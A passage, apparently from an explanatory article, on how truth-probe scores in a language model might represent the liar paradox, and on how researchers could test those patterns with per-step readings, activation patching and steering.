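| Neither | Both scores low | Both low | Both low |
| Both | Both scores high | Both high | Both high |
| One half | Both near 0.5 | Any two scores that add up to 1 | Truth score 0.5 or more |
| Oscillation | The high score alternates between truth and falsity | The scores stay where they start | Truth high, falsity low |

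Abstaining involves no claim about the statement, so it implies no particular pattern in the scores. It would be the natural choice if the scores changed with every rewording. That seems the most likely result for current models, because a change of wording or context can greatly change a truth probe's score even on plain facts.

Scores near 0.5 would be weak evidence, since uninformative activations can also produce them. They would be stronger evidence if they stayed near 0.5 across many rewordings while equally difficult sentences with ordinary truth values scored clearly high or low.

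To test for oscillation, the researchers would have to take the scores after each step of the model's written reasoning, as it moves from "suppose it is true" to "then it is false" and back. A single reading at the final full stop gives only one pair of scores, which can't alternate, and the sign changes between layers that Bae counted in April aren't rounds of evaluation. A careful model makes the same suppositions about a sentence with an ordinary truth value, so the researchers would also have to check that the alternation stops for ordinary sentences and continues for the paradox.

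If a stable pattern did appear, researchers would next need to test whether the model uses it. In the April study, Bae took 20 self-referential prompts that had led to contradictory replies and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the version with "That". This removed the contradiction in only 4 cases, 3 of them at the first layer, where the swap is almost the same as changing the word. The Riga answers allow a more precise test, in which researchers replace the activations for "Estonia" with those for "Europe". This should turn the paradoxical sentence into a false one. If the scores and the model's reply both changed accordingly, the pattern would at least depend on the right fact. To show that the model relies on the pattern itself, researchers would also have to shift the activations at the last sentence along the truth and falsity directions and check whether the reply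 changed to match.

An easier first step is to score the 16 liar sentences from the October study with the truth probe trained on arithmetic. This needs no new experiment, because Bae kept the activations for every prompt in the study, and anyone could do the scoring once Bae releases them as planned. A single score couldn't distinguish a gap from a glut, but the scores would measure the scatter that Jansma described.
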